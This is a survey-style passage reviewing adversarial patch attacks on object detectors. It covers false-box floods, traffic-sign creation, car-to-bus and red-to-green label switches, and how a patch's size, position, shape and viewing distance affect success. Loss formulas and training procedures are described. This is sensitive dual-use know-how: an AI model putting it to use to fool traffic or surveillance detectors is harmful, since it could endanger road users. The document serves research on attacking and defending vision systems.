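The targeted rate is a better measure, but a patch may still imitate its target. Some patches contain regions that closely resemble the target, such as apple-like shapes. Braunegg and colleagues argue that such a patch can still be adversarial if it affects the detector more strongly than a real apple would. Brown and colleagues had used a picture of a toaster for comparison, but Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph real apples or pictures of apples.

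### Floods of false boxes

Some attacks try to produce as many false boxes as possible, so they must get the boxes past non-maximum suppression. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two boxes are 100 pixels wide and their centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is two thirds, so non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both shrink to 15 pixels wide, they no longer overlap and both remain.

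For the classes under attack, Daedalus minimises the average over all boxes of

(score − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term raises each box's score towards 1 so that the box passes the detection threshold, and the second shrinks the box. The researchers also tried directly minimising the overlap between every pair of boxes, but this took longer and succeeded less often.

On 100 COCO photographs, the attack raised the number of boxes YOLOv3 reported from 812 to 286,469, or from about 8 per photograph to almost 2,900. In the strongest attacks, 99.9% of the boxes were false and mAP fell to zero. Discarding very small boxes hardly helped. DETR should resist this kind of increase because it has a fixed number of slots for detections.

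These figures come from faint changes to the whole image, which the researchers computed separately for each photograph, so the figures don't show what a universal patch can do. The researchers also made a printed poster by optimising one pattern over the frames of a video, with random changes of size, position and rotation. The poster worked indoors, and they observed that it also worked in other scenes. But the largest version worked only from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and within 19.5 degrees to either side. They don't report the share of frames in which it succeeded.

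Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, use false boxes to slow the detector down. If none of the boxes overlap, non-maximum suppression compares every pair, so twice as many boxes mean about four times as many comparisons. (The paper calls this growth factorial, but it is quadratic.) The attack adds one universal pattern to the whole image. The pattern is trained with a loss designed to raise the scores of weak candidates to just above the threshold, shrink their boxes, and preserve the detection of real objects so that nobody notices the attack.

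On driving images, a balanced setting increased the number of boxes that reach non-maximum suppression in YOLOv5 from about 80 to 9,000. Processing took 45% longer, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found without the patch. A setting that gave no weight to preserving real detections slowed video processing more, from about 40 frames per second to 16. In still images, that setting preserved only 18% of the real detections, so an operator would probably notice.

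Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector. The researchers tested the attack only digitally. An attacker would need access to the image itself, or could perhaps put a translucent sticker on the camera lens, which the researchers suggest for future work.

### Recent attacks on traffic-sign recognition

The most successful recent creation attack is DiffSign, which Ma, Wang and colleagues built around a text-to-image model. It guides the model towards pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a chosen traffic sign, whereas most earlier methods adjust individual pixels. An attacker could put a DiffSign picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

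In physical tests at various distances and angles and in different light, DiffSign succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. This was about 4.9 times the rate of Zhao and colleagues' older method, which implies a rate of about 17% for that method. Ma, Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result to pixel-level patterns, which they say fit the model used to make them too closely and often fail on other models.

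They also tested DiffSign on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial car brands, whose models they could not access, and report a 97% success rate over two types of sign. The hiding stickers that Wang and colleagues tested on cars nearly always failed. We would expect this difference if the cars' systems store a sign after a single detection, but the methods and tests also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from creating a false sign rather than hiding a real one.

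Recent research on general-purpose detectors has concentrated on hiding objects. Bayer and colleagues' 2026 attack suppresses detections, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) does the same in YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer YOLOS. The success rates for creating false detections of everyday objects, such as apples and suitcases, still come mainly from tests on 2019 detectors.

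## How can a patch change the label of a detected object?

In a label-switch attack, the patch has to lower the score of the true class and raise the score of another class in the same boxes, while leaving the detector's confidence that an object is there high enough to keep those boxes.

Non-maximum suppression makes changing the label harder, because it never removes a "car" box for overlapping a "bus" box, however closely the two overlap. In the invented example below, three candidate boxes fit the same car and the threshold is 0.25.

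| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | car, 0.85 | car, 0.75 | car, 0.60 | a car |
| Patch lowers "car" only | car, 0.20 | car, 0.15 | car, 0.10 | nothing |
| Patch switches two boxes | bus, 0.80 | bus, 0.70 | car, 0.60 | a bus and a car |
| Patch switches all three | bus, 0.80 | bus, 0.70 | bus, 0.55 | a bus |

The third row shows a double detection, in which the detector reports one object as two. This is at best a partial success for the attacker, because the true label is still in the output. Double detections may be rarer in detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR, but none of the studies below attacked such a detector.

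### Stop signs that become people

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, altered stop signs so that Faster R-CNN would report them as a person or a sports ball. Several of the detector's proposals usually cover the sign, and the attack has to change the class of each one. The loss is

(1/m) · Σᵢ L(rᵢ, y′) + c · ‖x′ − x₀‖²

where L(rᵢ, y′) measures how far the classification of proposal rᵢ is from the target class y′, and m is the number of proposals. The second term penalises differences between the altered sign x′ and a real sign x₀, with weight c. Training averages this loss over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations.

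The detector's method of pruning proposals has no usable gradient, so at each step Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient only through the second stage.

ShapeShifter recolours the whole sign except the white lettering, so it is not a patch in the usual sense. The researchers left the lettering unchanged so that people would still recognise the sign.

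Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The "person" sign succeeded in 13 photographs (87%). The "sports ball" sign succeeded in 6 (40%), and Faster R-CNN classified it as a cake in 8 others. An attack counted as successful if the target class had the highest score, even if the sign was also detected as a stop sign. A separate tally of every stop-sign detection implies that this happened in 2 of the 13 "person" successes.

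They then filmed the signs from a slowly moving car.

| Faster R-CNN's output | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | 190 frames (47%) | 160 frames (36%) |
| Stop sign | 1 frame | 0 frames |
| Nothing | 214 frames (53%) | 284 frames (64%) |

In one more frame, the detector reported the second sign as both an apple and a sports ball. It found an ordinary stop sign next to the altered one in every frame, so distance alone doesn't explain the misses. In the frames taken from the car, the attack hid the sign more often than it changed the label.

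One remedy is to penalise patches that stop the detector from finding an object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, where they altered a 40 km/h sign so that YOLOv5 would label it as 60. Their loss includes the term 1/P, where P is the probability that the box contains an object. This term grows without limit as P approaches zero, so hiding the sign would raise the loss. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 92.9% of 645 frames. But the task was easier than ShapeShifter's, since the two speed limits differ by one digit and the detector was trained only on traffic signs.

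### A patch that turns cars into buses

Some traffic systems give buses priority at junctions, so a driver could benefit if a detector labelled their car as a bus. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) presents a hood patch designed to cause this error. Unlike stop signs, cars vary in shape and colour, and a roadside camera sees them from changing angles.

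Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the detector on an unaltered video frame and record its final "car" boxes, leaving out cars that are very small or cut off by the edge of the frame.
2. Add noise to the patch, vary its brightness and contrast, and paste it onto the hood of each recorded car.
3. Run the detector on the altered frame and collect the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression.
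4. Keep every candidate that has an IoU of at least 0.45 with a recorded car box, whatever its class.
5. Compute the loss on these candidates and adjust the patch.

Step 4 is the main innovation. Selecting candidates by overlap keeps a candidate in training even after the patch has changed its label from "car" to "truck" but not yet to "bus". A simpler method that trained only on candidates the detector still labels as cars would drop it. Collecting the candidates before suppression also matters, because suppression removes the weaker "car" boxes that could later cause a double detection.

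The loss has two main terms and a smoothness term like the one Thys and colleagues used:

L = 0.2 · L_car + 0.8 · L_bus + 3 · L_tv

- L_car is the average of −log(1 − s_car) over the candidates currently labelled as cars, where s_car is the class score for "car". It falls as that score falls.
- L_bus is the average of −log(s_bus) over all the candidates from step 4. It falls as the score for "bus" rises.

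The loss needs both terms because YOLOv5 scores each class separately, so raising "bus" doesn't lower "car". Raising "bus" gets four times the weight because a candidate drops out of training if its best score, objectness times class score, falls below the detection threshold. If a candidate has an objectness of 0.9 and the patch cuts "car" to 0.2 while "bus" is still at 0.1, the best score is 0.18, and the detector discards the box before the patch can change its label. If "bus" reaches 0.5 first, the best score is at least 0.45, and the detector keeps the box however low "car" falls.

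This loss has no term that raises or lowers objectness. Earlier work suggests that leaving objectness alone is enough to preserve the box. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) displayed patches on flat screens attached to a car. Patches trained to lower only the "car" class score left YOLOv2's objectness intact, and in one example the detector drew a box around the car and labelled it "person". Thys and colleagues had accidentally produced a similar effect with the patch that came to resemble a teddy bear.

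### Placing the patch on the hood

Thys and colleagues pasted their patch into the middle of each person's box, but the middle of a car's box is often the windscreen. Shapira and colleagues move the patch according to the car's position in the frame:

x_patch = x + α · (y · max(x, 1 − x))² · (x − 0.5)

y_patch = y + β · y² · (y − 0.5)

Here x and y give the centre of the car's box on a scale from 0 to 1, measured from the top left of the frame, and α and β are settings for each camera. The first formula doesn't move the patch sideways on a car halfway across the frame. It moves the patch right on a car near the right edge, and further right if the car is also low in the frame and so close to the camera. The second formula moves the patch down on nearby cars and slightly up on distant ones.

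With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and β = 1, the patch for a car at x = 0.9 and y = 0.8 shifts 0.04 to the right and 0.19 down. The shift is probably relative to the size of the car's box, though the paper doesn't specify this, because moving the patch down by 0.19 of the frame's height would put it below most cars.

### Results on video and on toy cars

In the main test, the researchers digitally added the patch to 1,084 detected cars in traffic footage. YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, changed the label from car to bus for 94.6% of them, compared with 4.2% for a patch of random colours. The optimised patch's rate of double detections was 12.2%. Because 94.6% and 12.2% add up to more than 100%, some cars must count towards both figures. The detector therefore reported between 82% and 88% of the cars as a bus without also reporting a car.

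Selecting candidates by overlap worked much better than selecting them by label. With label selection, the patch switched only 55.3% of cars, and double detections rose to 42.6%.

The training and test frames came from the same eight-minute video, so some cars may appear in both. But the patch also switched the labels of 89.8% and 93.5% of cars in videos from two other cameras, which is good evidence that it works on cars in general.

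The evidence for other target classes is weaker. The only other target was "truck", at 88.9%, and trucks and buses both resemble cars. Hoory and colleagues found that YOLOv2 sometimes relabelled their car as a bus or truck even though they had not chosen a target. When they also penalised those two labels, the detector found no car, bus or truck in 72% of frames, and its most common labels included cake, boat and traffic light. Less similar labels are possible, but that attack used several screens and didn't target a particular label.

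In a very small physical test, Shapira and colleagues put printed patches on two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed them driving towards the camera, for about 80 frames per video. The success rate was 95.9%, compared with 3.7% for a random patch, and the double-detection rate was 7.5%. Three or four seconds of similar frames from each toy can't show how often the patch would work on real cars in traffic. The researchers also published a short demonstration on a real car, but they give no success rate for it in the paper.

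The toy cars are more useful for comparing versions of the attack. A patch trained in the middle of the box worked in only 68.6% of frames when placed on the hood. Moving the standard patch to the door hardly changed the success rate (94.2%), but double detections rose to 33.3%. On the trunk, the success rate was 83% and double detections were 20.8%. Squeezing the patch into a narrow rectangle reduced success to 72.6%.

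### Other detectors

The patch was much less effective on detectors that the researchers had not used to make it. Each cell below gives the share of cars relabeled as "bus", followed by the rate of double detections.

| Detector attacked | Random colours | Patch made on YOLOv3 | Patch made on YOLOv4 | Patch made on YOLOv5s | Patch made on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1% / 40.6% | 90.5% / 14.4% | 23.1% / 60.0% | 9.7% / 31.2% | 77.8% / 25.4% |
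| YOLOv4 | 3.2% / 0% | 42.5% / 27.6% | 88.0% / 12.3% | 10.4% / 43.0% | 87.6% / 30.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 4.2% / 7.1% | 40.3% / 61.3% | 19.7% / 41.1% | 94.6% / 12.2% | 86.3% / 25.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5% / 14.5% | 40.3% / 58.3% | 17.9% / 45.2% | 47.8% / 46.7% | 56.9% / 45.3% |

The YOLOv5s patch switched the label of 47.8% of cars on Faster R-CNN but only 9.7% on YOLOv3, which is more closely related to YOLOv5s. Many of the failures were double detections, though these don't always indicate a partial success, since on YOLOv3 random colours caused more of them (40.6%) than the YOLOv5s patch did (31.2%).

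Training on all three YOLO versions at once raised the rate on YOLOv3 from 9.7% to 77.8%, but this no longer tests transfer because YOLOv3 was used in training. On Faster R-CNN, the only detector in the table outside the training group, the rate rose from 47.8% to 56.9%, a useful but much smaller gain. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact model, but their results support this mainly when the model is one the attacker trained on.

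They also report a patch trained on two models, which they list as YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. The second model was probably YOLOv5s, because the patch changed the labels of 85.6% of cars on YOLOv5s but only 29.7% on YOLOv3.

Altered signs can also fail to fool detectors other than the one they were made for. Four of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in at least 11 of the 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign from ShapeShifter. Jia and colleagues compared two attacks developed on YOLOv5, one that hides the 40 km/h sign from the detector and one that makes the detector label it as 60 km/h.

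| Detector | Sign hidden | Sign read as 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% | 58.6% |
| SSD | 95.4% | 46.4% |
| RetinaNet | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| CenterNet | 97.6% | 0% |

On YOLOv5 itself, the two attacks were almost equally successful in the driving test, at 96.5% for hiding the sign and 92.9% for switching its label. Switching to a chosen label therefore depends much more on the specific detector than hiding the sign does. *SwitchPatch* also describes a stop-sign patch that can either hide the sign or change its label, depending on the colour of light shining on it. In digital tests, it hid the sign in 91% to 96% of cases and changed the label in 75% to 92%, depending on the detector. Because one patch had to do both, each rate might be higher for a patch designed to do only one.

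### Was the car patch the first?

Shapira and colleagues claim too much when they write that no earlier research had proposed a misclassification attack on detectors with the patch on the target object. Two years earlier, the screens that Hoory and colleagues attached to a car made YOLOv2 mislabel it, though not as a class chosen in advance. Jia and colleagues did choose the class, but they altered a sign, whose appearance is fixed.

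*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the closest precedent. Huang and colleagues made patterns for people to wear, with "dog" or "bird" as the target class, and the same patterns worked on volunteers of different builds. In videos of people walking towards the camera, Faster R-CNN correctly detected a person in only 865 of 3,693 frames, and the published examples show people labelled as dogs. But the strongest version used eight patterns on each person, and the study measured how often the label "person" disappeared, not how often "dog" replaced it.

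A narrower claim still holds despite these precedents. The car patch is a single patch that gives varied objects a chosen label, and the rate at which that label appeared was measured.

### Red lights that become green

The most recent patch designed specifically to switch labels appears to be one that Pavlitska and colleagues placed under traffic lights in 2025. They chose to switch labels rather than hide the lights because an automated car may have a map of where the lights are. If the detector misses a light, the car can treat its state as unknown, but a false green light could send the car through the junction.

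The loss used to train the patches rewards detections with the wrong colour and the correct bounding box. It also penalises green areas on the patch, because the detector might report these as extra lights. On images from four datasets, the patches made YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 report red lights as green, though in two of the datasets the detectors missed some lights or reported false ones on the patch. The paper gives no success rates.

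Tests with a portable traffic light suggest that some apparent label switches are two separate effects. The printed patch made without the box term produced green detections, but in a Grad-CAM heatmap, the evidence for green was at the top of the patch. The attack therefore seems to have hidden the red light and created a false green detection just below it. The patch made with the box term switched the label in digital images, but when printed it only hid the red light.

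The researchers also tried the attack on a self-driving research car that combined YOLOv8 with a map and information from earlier frames. Under a clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the car's confidence. Under cloud, it sometimes switched the label, and the car continued towards the red light without slowing. Within 7 metres, the output sometimes alternated between red and green, which made the car brake hard and then release. Within 2 metres, the car always recognised the red light, but by then it was too late to stop before the line. At junctions with several relevant lights, changing the label of only one had no effect because the car relied on the others. The patches were trained on pictures of the lights at the test site, so these drives don't show whether a patch would work at junctions not used in training.

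## How much do a patch's size, position and shape matter?

Researchers call patches small without agreeing on how to measure size. Liu and colleagues describe a 40 × 40 pixel DPatch as small, but it covers 3.2% of a 224 × 224 image and only 0.9% of a 416 × 416 one. The table gives the share of the image covered at three common input sizes. Many classifiers use the first two, and many YOLO detectors use the third.

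| Patch (pixels) | 224 × 224 image | 299 × 299 image | 416 × 416 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 40 × 40 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 100 × 100 | 19.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| 120 × 120 | 28.7% | 16.1% | 8.3% |

It is easy to make mistakes when converting a patch's dimensions to a percentage of the image's area. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) says a 10 × 10 patch covers "barely 2%" of a 224 × 224 image, but the correct figure is about 0.2%.

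For a patch attached to an object, the share of the object it covers is more informative than the share of the image. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the patch's side to a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Suppose the fraction is 0.2 and the box measures 100 × 240 pixels, so its diagonal is 260. The patch is then 52 pixels wide and covers 11% of the box, but only 1.6% of a 416 × 416 image. If the person stands twice as far away, the patch still covers 11% of the box, but only 0.4% of the image.

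### How large does a patch have to be?

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues ran the most careful test of patch size on a detector in *Suppress with a Patch* (2022). They optimised patches to lower the average objectness in YOLOv3, aiming to hide every object in a COCO image. To measure success, they compared the number of objects detected with the patch and with a plain white square of the same size in the same position. If the detector finds eight objects with the white square and two with the patch, the success rate for that image is 75%. This comparison avoids counting objects as successes just because the patch covers them.

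In a test on eight images, patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels (about 2% of the image) had success rates below 50%. The rate passed 90% at 100 × 100 pixels (5.8% of the image), and larger patches raised it only slightly. Because the test used so few images, the exact sizes at which success rises are uncertain.

Hoory and colleagues found a similar levelling off when they digitally inserted patches into video of a car. A screen covering 15% of the car's back hid or relabelled the car in over 90% of frames. Smaller screens did much worse and larger ones only slightly better.

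The starting pattern mattered less than size. Pavlitskaya and colleagues started their patches from black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise, and none had a clear advantage in the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues' grocery stickers did benefit from their starting pattern, but it already contained textures from product photographs.

Size can also determine whether a defence works. The adversarial clothes study tested Yu and colleagues' defence, which limits feature strength, on a person detector. As patches grew, the detector's average precision stayed above 60% if they were made without the defence in mind, but fell quickly if they were optimised to overcome it. Once the optimised patches had sides 1.5 times the standard length (2.25 times the area), the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

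### Why random placement makes a stronger patch

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also compared ways of placing a 100 × 100 patch during training. One patch always appeared in the centre of the image, another appeared at random positions inside a window that grew from the centre, and a third appeared anywhere in the image from the start. For the last two, they tried both a single position for each batch of training images and a different position for each image.

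| Position during training | Success rate, one position per batch | Success rate, a new position for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 18.2% | |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Anywhere | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The patch trained in the centre had a 95% success rate when tested in exactly the same place. Moving it by a single pixel cut that to about 18%. Karmon and colleagues had seen the same fragility in classifier patches made for one image and one location, but this patch had been trained on 10,000 images. Training on many images evidently doesn't make a patch work in other positions if its own position never changes. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports a similar failure in robot-control models, where a patch optimised for one corner had almost no effect in the other three.

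A likely cause is the way the network shrinks the image. YOLOv3 halves the resolution five times to reach its coarsest grid, each time computing its output at only every second position. Moving the patch by 32 pixels therefore produces nearly the same features one cell further along, but moving it by one pixel makes the network sample the pattern at different points, and fine details may no longer have the same effect. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 such alignments between patch and grid, and a patch trained in one place is trained on only one of them.

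Random placement exposes the patch to all alignments, so training favours details that work in most of them. The resulting patch is weaker than the fixed patch at the fixed patch's one ideal position (73.5% against 95%), but far stronger anywhere else.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Ten training runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.75 points, more than the gain from giving each image its own position. The growing window, which the researchers designed to make training easier, was no better than simple random placement and took just as long.

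None of these patches hid objects when printed. The researchers then added random rotations, colours and sizes from 60 to 120 pixels to the training. With these changes, the randomly placed patches averaged 56.1% and the growing-window patches 35.8%. These averages probably come from COCO images with the same changes applied, since the paper doesn't mention a set of camera images. Random placement had a much larger advantage here than in the simpler test.

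### Where in the picture does a patch work best?

A patch trained to work anywhere in an image can still work better in some positions than in others. Kimhi and colleagues took ten published classifier patches, which Kumar and Agarwal also used, and pasted them into ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart. One patch, 50 pixels wide, changed ResNet-50's prediction in 39% of images when placed at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it changed the prediction. For a version only 10 pixels wide, 69% of images still had such a position.

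The 84% figure applies to an attacker who can try thousands of positions on each photograph and keep the best. Some photographs are so close to being misclassified that covering the right spot with anything might change the label. Because the study includes no plain square for comparison, it shows how much position matters but not how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern.

Kimhi and colleagues also tested a placement rule that needs no access to the classifier. A separate network marks which pixels belong to an object, and the patch goes where it covers the most of them. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%. The average gain over random placement on four ordinary networks was 6.5 points in the paper's table but 8 in its text. Part of that gain presumably comes from hiding more of the object.

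A remote patch works best close to its target. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), one such patch stopped hiding an object once the gap between them reached about 400 pixels. The range depended on the size of the patch, the size of the object and the resolution of the scene.

An attacker may have to give up the best position to avoid being noticed. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered only a ring along the edge of traffic signs, leaving the numbers and symbols untouched. The ring's width was 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. A generator network produced the ring, with penalties for colours and textures that differed from the surroundings.

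At its best point in training, the attack made four sign classifiers fail on 80% to 92% of images. Wider rings worked better but hid more of the sign. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered pictures of signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier it was made for and in 43% to 52% on the other three. The researchers had chosen the pictures that transferred best in digital tests, so the rates for typical pictures are probably lower.

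A patch around the edge of a sign can therefore work, at least against classifiers at close range. But the generator makes a different ring for each image, so this isn't a universal patch. The study also doesn't test whether a detector would still find the sign in a street scene.

### Why rectangles are not the best shape

Most patches are square because squares are easy to paste and print. Oonishi and Nakai (2022), in *Optimal Remote Adversarial Patches are NOT Rectangles*, worked out a better shape from how a convolutional network spreads information. In their model, each patch pixel starts with an influence of 1 and every other pixel with 0. Each 3 × 3 layer then replaces every value with the average of itself and its eight neighbors.

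After one layer, the influence of a single patch pixel is spread evenly over nine positions. After two, it covers 25 positions, with 9/81 in the centre, 6/81 in each of the four positions directly beside it and only 1/81 in each outer corner. After n layers, the influence near the centre is roughly proportional to

exp( −3(x² + y²) / 4n )

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the original pixel. The formula depends only on x² + y², the squared distance, so positions at the same distance receive the same influence. A square filter therefore spreads the effect in near-circles. This gives a theoretical basis for the bell curve that Yu and colleagues' defence relies on.

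The best remote patch consists of the permitted pixels closest to the target. Oonishi and Nakai targeted the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 416 × 416 image and allowed patches only in strips along the left and right edges. The best pixels in each strip formed a segment of a circle, with the straight side facing the centre. A rectangle of the same area has corners farther from the target, where its pixels contribute less.

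One test compared rectangular patches with circle segments on YOLOv2 with VOC images, using two patches with a total area of 9,800 pixels (5.7% of the image). Each class's score was the highest detection score in each image, averaged over the images. The average over all classes was 12.81% with rectangles and 9.27% with circle segments. For people, the score was 26.2% with rectangles and 12.7% with circle segments. Scores were higher with circle segments for six of the 20 classes, including aeroplanes and cows, but all six were below 10% with rectangles.

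In a second experiment, the optimisation determined the shape. It started with both strips full and penalised every pixel that wasn't black, so that only useful pixels would remain. The remaining pixels again formed parts of a circle around the centre. This result supports the model, because the optimisation didn't use the model. But the shapes covered 26% and 34% of the image, far more than a practical patch would.

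The number and position of the patches seem to matter more than their shape. *Multiple Remote Adversarial Patches* cites a source for the 12.81% score with two rectangular patches, and compares it with 50.95% for Saha and colleagues' single corner patch, which had about the same total area. Replacing the corner patch with two at the sides thus lowered the score by 38 points, while rounding the corners of those two patches lowered it by less than 4 more.

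Oonishi and Nakai (2025), in *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the best patch shape depends on the structure of the detector's network, and that crescents were strongest in a test imitating autonomous driving. A crescent fits the earlier reasoning, since it can curve around a region without covering it. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, also fooled detectors with patches shaped like grids and asteroids, which spread a small number of changed pixels over a wider area.

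### How distance and angle weaken a patch

A patch's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. Suppose a printed patch is 200 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide video frame when it is 2 metres away. At 10 metres it is 40 pixels wide, and each pixel averages the area that 25 pixels covered at 2 metres. If the detector then shrinks the frame to 416 pixels wide, the patch is less than 9 pixels wide. At that size, fine stripes and dots have blended together, and only the broadest shapes and colours are left.

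*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) compared how rotation, location and scale affect patches and singled out scale as the one with a significant effect. Physical tests on people are consistent with this finding. One patch in *DOEPatch* (2023) succeeded in 53% of photographs taken from 2 to 4 metres, and its success rate fell at longer distances as the patch appeared smaller and more blurred. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) was most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, which the paper calls a moderate distance, although a surveillance camera would usually be farther away.

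At very short distances, the problem is that part of the patch may be outside the picture. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) addresses both long and short distances with a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself, so a part seen from nearby can resemble the whole seen from far away. Training also includes simulated blur, which favours patterns that work without fine detail. The self-similar design extends the nested patterns of Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign.

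The drawback of a self-similar pattern is that its pixels are not independent. Changing a detail in one part also affects its copies, and a change that helps at one scale may hurt at another. The paper introduces two measures of how such local changes affect the whole patch. It reports that the patches had high success rates against several detectors in digital tests and still had an effect in physical tests with different lighting, motion and viewing angles.

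A moderate viewing angle matters less than distance. In *Breaking the Illusion*, the patch still worked when tilted up to 40° away from the camera, which reduces its apparent width or height to 77%. But it stopped working when rotated by more than 20° in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Such a rotation changes the direction of every edge in the pattern, whereas a tilt mostly squeezes the pattern.

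### Screens that change with the camera's position

A flat patch cannot work at steep viewing angles, because it is barely visible to the camera. This is a particular problem on a car, whose back and sides face different ways. To address this, Hoory and colleagues attached screens to more than one side of the car and changed the patches as the camera moved.

They divided a training video of the car by viewing angle, optimised a set of patches for each part, and measured the success rate. If the rate improved, they divided the video further and tried again. The tests took place in an underground car park with the camera 4 metres from the car, and a frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 didn't detect a car.

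With one unchanging patch on a screen at the back, the best success rate was 43%. Adding a second screen on the side, also with one unchanging patch, raised it to 74%. Switching between two sets of patches raised the best result for that range of angles to 81%, but three or four sets did worse. From the side, a single patch succeeded in 90% of frames and two in only 12%. The second screen therefore helped much more than switching, possibly because dividing just 471 training frames among more patches left fewer for each.

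The best combination succeeded in 80% of frames over a 90° range. In sunlight, reflections and glare on the screens cut its success rate to 23%. It worked in only about 12% of frames on YOLOv3. The researchers switched the patches by hand, so a real attacker would need a way to track the camera.

### Choosing position, pattern and size together

A patch's position, pattern and size depend on one another, since a good position may allow a smaller patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, from June 2026, describes PatchBandit, an attack that searches for all three. It needs only the detector's scores, but it makes a new patch for each image, so its patches are not universal.

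The search works as follows:

1. Start with a small random patch and a grid of possible positions.
2. Predict how well each position will work from features such as its distance from an object and the contrast around it. Choose one, with some randomness so that the search also explores uncertain positions.
3. Try several random variations of the patch there, and move its pixels towards the variations that lower the score of the image's most confidently detected class.
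4. Use the result to improve the predictions for step 2.
5. If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, enlarge the patch to the next size.

A patch counts as successful if the detector's score for the original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends no higher than 0.10. The score is measured on the plain image, without averaging over rotations or other changes. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 doesn't count because the final score is still too high. If the detector now reports a boat as a cat, the patch has succeeded, because only the original class has to disappear.

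| Detector | Adaptive size: success / median area | Fixed 80 × 80 (3.7%) | Fixed 160 × 160 (14.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% / 8.32% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% / 0.92% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% / 8.32% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

The size an attacker needs depends heavily on the detector. On a 416 × 416 image, the median areas correspond to patches 120 pixels wide for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 40 pixels wide for Faster R-CNN. The adaptive patches were also more successful than larger fixed ones, though not purely because their size was well chosen. On YOLOv5, the adaptive attack also used a median of 1,079 queries, compared with 133 for the larger fixed patch.

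Elsewhere, the paper gives the first figure as 49 and concludes that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack that used about 110,000. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of about 22 for both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so the lower ones probably count rounds of the search, each with many queries. If so, PatchBandit needs about a hundred times fewer queries than the earlier attack. The reported fall in confidence for Faster R-CNN is only 0.075, which is impossible as an average if nine in ten attacks passed a test that requires a fall of 0.25.

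The results give little support to the rule for choosing positions. A version that ignored the features in step 2 succeeded in 78.9% of cases on YOLOv5 and 61.3% on YOLOS, slightly more than the full method, and matched it on Faster R-CNN. Searching over positions may still help, but using information about objects and contrast in advance apparently didn't help. The study also has no plain patches for comparison, so some successes may come from the patch covering the object.

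A small physical test used one printed patch on three bottles, photographed from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 classified the original bottle as a chair in one photograph and a television in another. It still classified the two new bottles as bottles, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but it placed their boxes badly, so neither would have passed the strict test.

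## Are vision transformers easier to fool with patches than convolutional networks?

A patch made for one particular image usually fools a vision transformer more easily than a convolutional network of similar size. The answer for universal patches is much less certain. Few studies have tried them on transformers, and none of those below compares universal patches on a transformer and a convolutional classifier with the same training.

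### Tokens and attention

Each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring values, so a patch's influence spreads outwards gradually. A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each square into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Many transformers add a class token, which combines information from the other tokens and is used to classify the image.

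Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It then scores how well the query of token i matches the key of token j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

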